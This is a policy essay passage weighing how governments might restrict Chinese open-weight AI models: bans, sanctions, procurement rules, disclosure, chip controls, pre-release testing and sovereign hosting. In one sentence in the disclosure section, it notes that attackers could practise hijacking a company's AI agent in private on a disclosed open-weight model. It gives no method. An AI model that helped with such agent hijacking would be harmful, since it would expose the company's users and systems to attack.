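Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on Chinese models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government would first have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, and Thomson Reuters told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Companies could avoid a ban on only the original files by retraining the models slightly, but a ban that covered every descendant would include American products whose origins are hard to check.

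A ban could still protect customers from hidden behaviour in Chinese models, and it would be easier to enforce against hosts than against private users. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would give hosts a reason to watch their customers. Attackers could move to a foreign host or rent processors, but some would lack the skill or money to run a large model themselves.

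Placing a developer on the Entity List would have less effect than is often assumed, because it does not forbid Americans to use what the developer publishes. Z.ai was already on the list when Nvidia began hosting GLM-5.2 and when CAISI, part of the department that maintains the list, downloaded the model to test it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of financial sanctions over distillation. Sanctions could go further than listing by stopping Americans from doing business with a developer. They would probably have the most effect on models such as Kimi K3, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, whereas a company using an MIT-licensed model does not have to deal with its developer.

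Procurement rules are easier to enforce, because the government can write them into its own contracts. They also address a weakness in its systems. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Extending the rules to contractors would have wider effects. SpaceX, a major government contractor, has bought Anysphere, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi. Officials would have to decide whether a contractor may use such a model in work unrelated to the government. The rules would also need an exception for research, as in the 2025 bill, so that CAISI could test the models that worry Congress.

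Disclosure costs companies little and would help officials learn which of them depend on Chinese models. But customers cannot learn from a line on a website whether their data goes to China or stays on an isolated American server, which matters more for privacy than the model's origin. Disclosure could also help attackers, who could download the open-weight model a company names and practise hijacking the company's agent in private. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk but would not create the public pressure that officials reportedly want.

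Chip controls affect the next model, not the current one. The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If no better open-weight model followed, that lag would grow to about eight months after half a year and 14 months after a year. Other developers would probably shorten it, and Z.ai already serves its models on Chinese chips.

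If Chan is right that a shortage of processors makes open release more attractive, a control meant to slow Chinese AI may lead to fewer models but give developers more reason to publish the weights of each one.

Testing before release is the only measure in the table that could stop a dangerous model from becoming public. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours making it compulsory for every model, wherever it comes from. But no American agency can order Moonshot to wait. Chinese developers have recently offered models through their own APIs, or at least announced them, 11 to 14 days before publishing the weights. Outsiders can use that time for quick tests, but it is less than half of the 30 days in the American scheme, and the developer need not act on the results. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate to prevent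 biological attacks, since they would endanger China too.

Even for American developers, compulsory testing could conflict with the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that licensing the export of encryption source code violated it, but the full court withdrew the decision for rehearing. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, which is not true of weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech anyway. Testing only for specific dangerous abilities, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend than a general power to refuse publication.

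Even after a dangerous model is public, governments can make attacks harder and punish the attackers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls need to act at the right chokepoints, and export law does not cover one of them, software repair. The June executive order creates a clearinghouse to find and verify software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. It also promotes access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and directs prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI. These measures work the same way whether the attacker used an open model such as Kimi, a closed one such as Claude, or no model.

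### Countries that depend on foreign weights

Many governments want more control over the AI used in their countries, an aim often called AI sovereignty. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, this aim has grown from a niche concern into a widely shared priority. Open weights give governments a cheap way to start, because they can adapt an existing model to their country's language and run it on their own machines. The blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built at least partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

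US senators complained in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the administration's unpredictable restrictions give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, with China giving the weights away and then selling the services around them. A country can avoid much of this dependency by hosting the models itself. Renting the 64 linked processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $5.3 million a year at Nebius's B300 price, which most governments could afford. The processors would still come from Nvidia and be subject to American export rules.

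China's October draft shows that countries hosting their own models still depend on foreign developers for new ones. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing their strongest models, other countries would receive no successors to the ones they had. A translation service might work well for years on an old model, but a national cyber-defence team would have trouble much sooner, because attackers could move on to newer models while its own stayed the same. The same could happen if an American developer stopped publishing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* raised this concern about Meta. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, but the model's restrictive licence makes it an awkward basis for a national project.

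Training its own competitive model would make a country more independent but would cost far more than hosting an existing one. Z.ai spent $317 million on research and development in six months, about 60 times the yearly rent for those 64 processors. Several countries could share that expense, or support Mistral in return for a promise to keep publishing weights. A smaller country could store models from several developers and test its services on each, which would cost little and give it time to find a replacement if one supplier closed.
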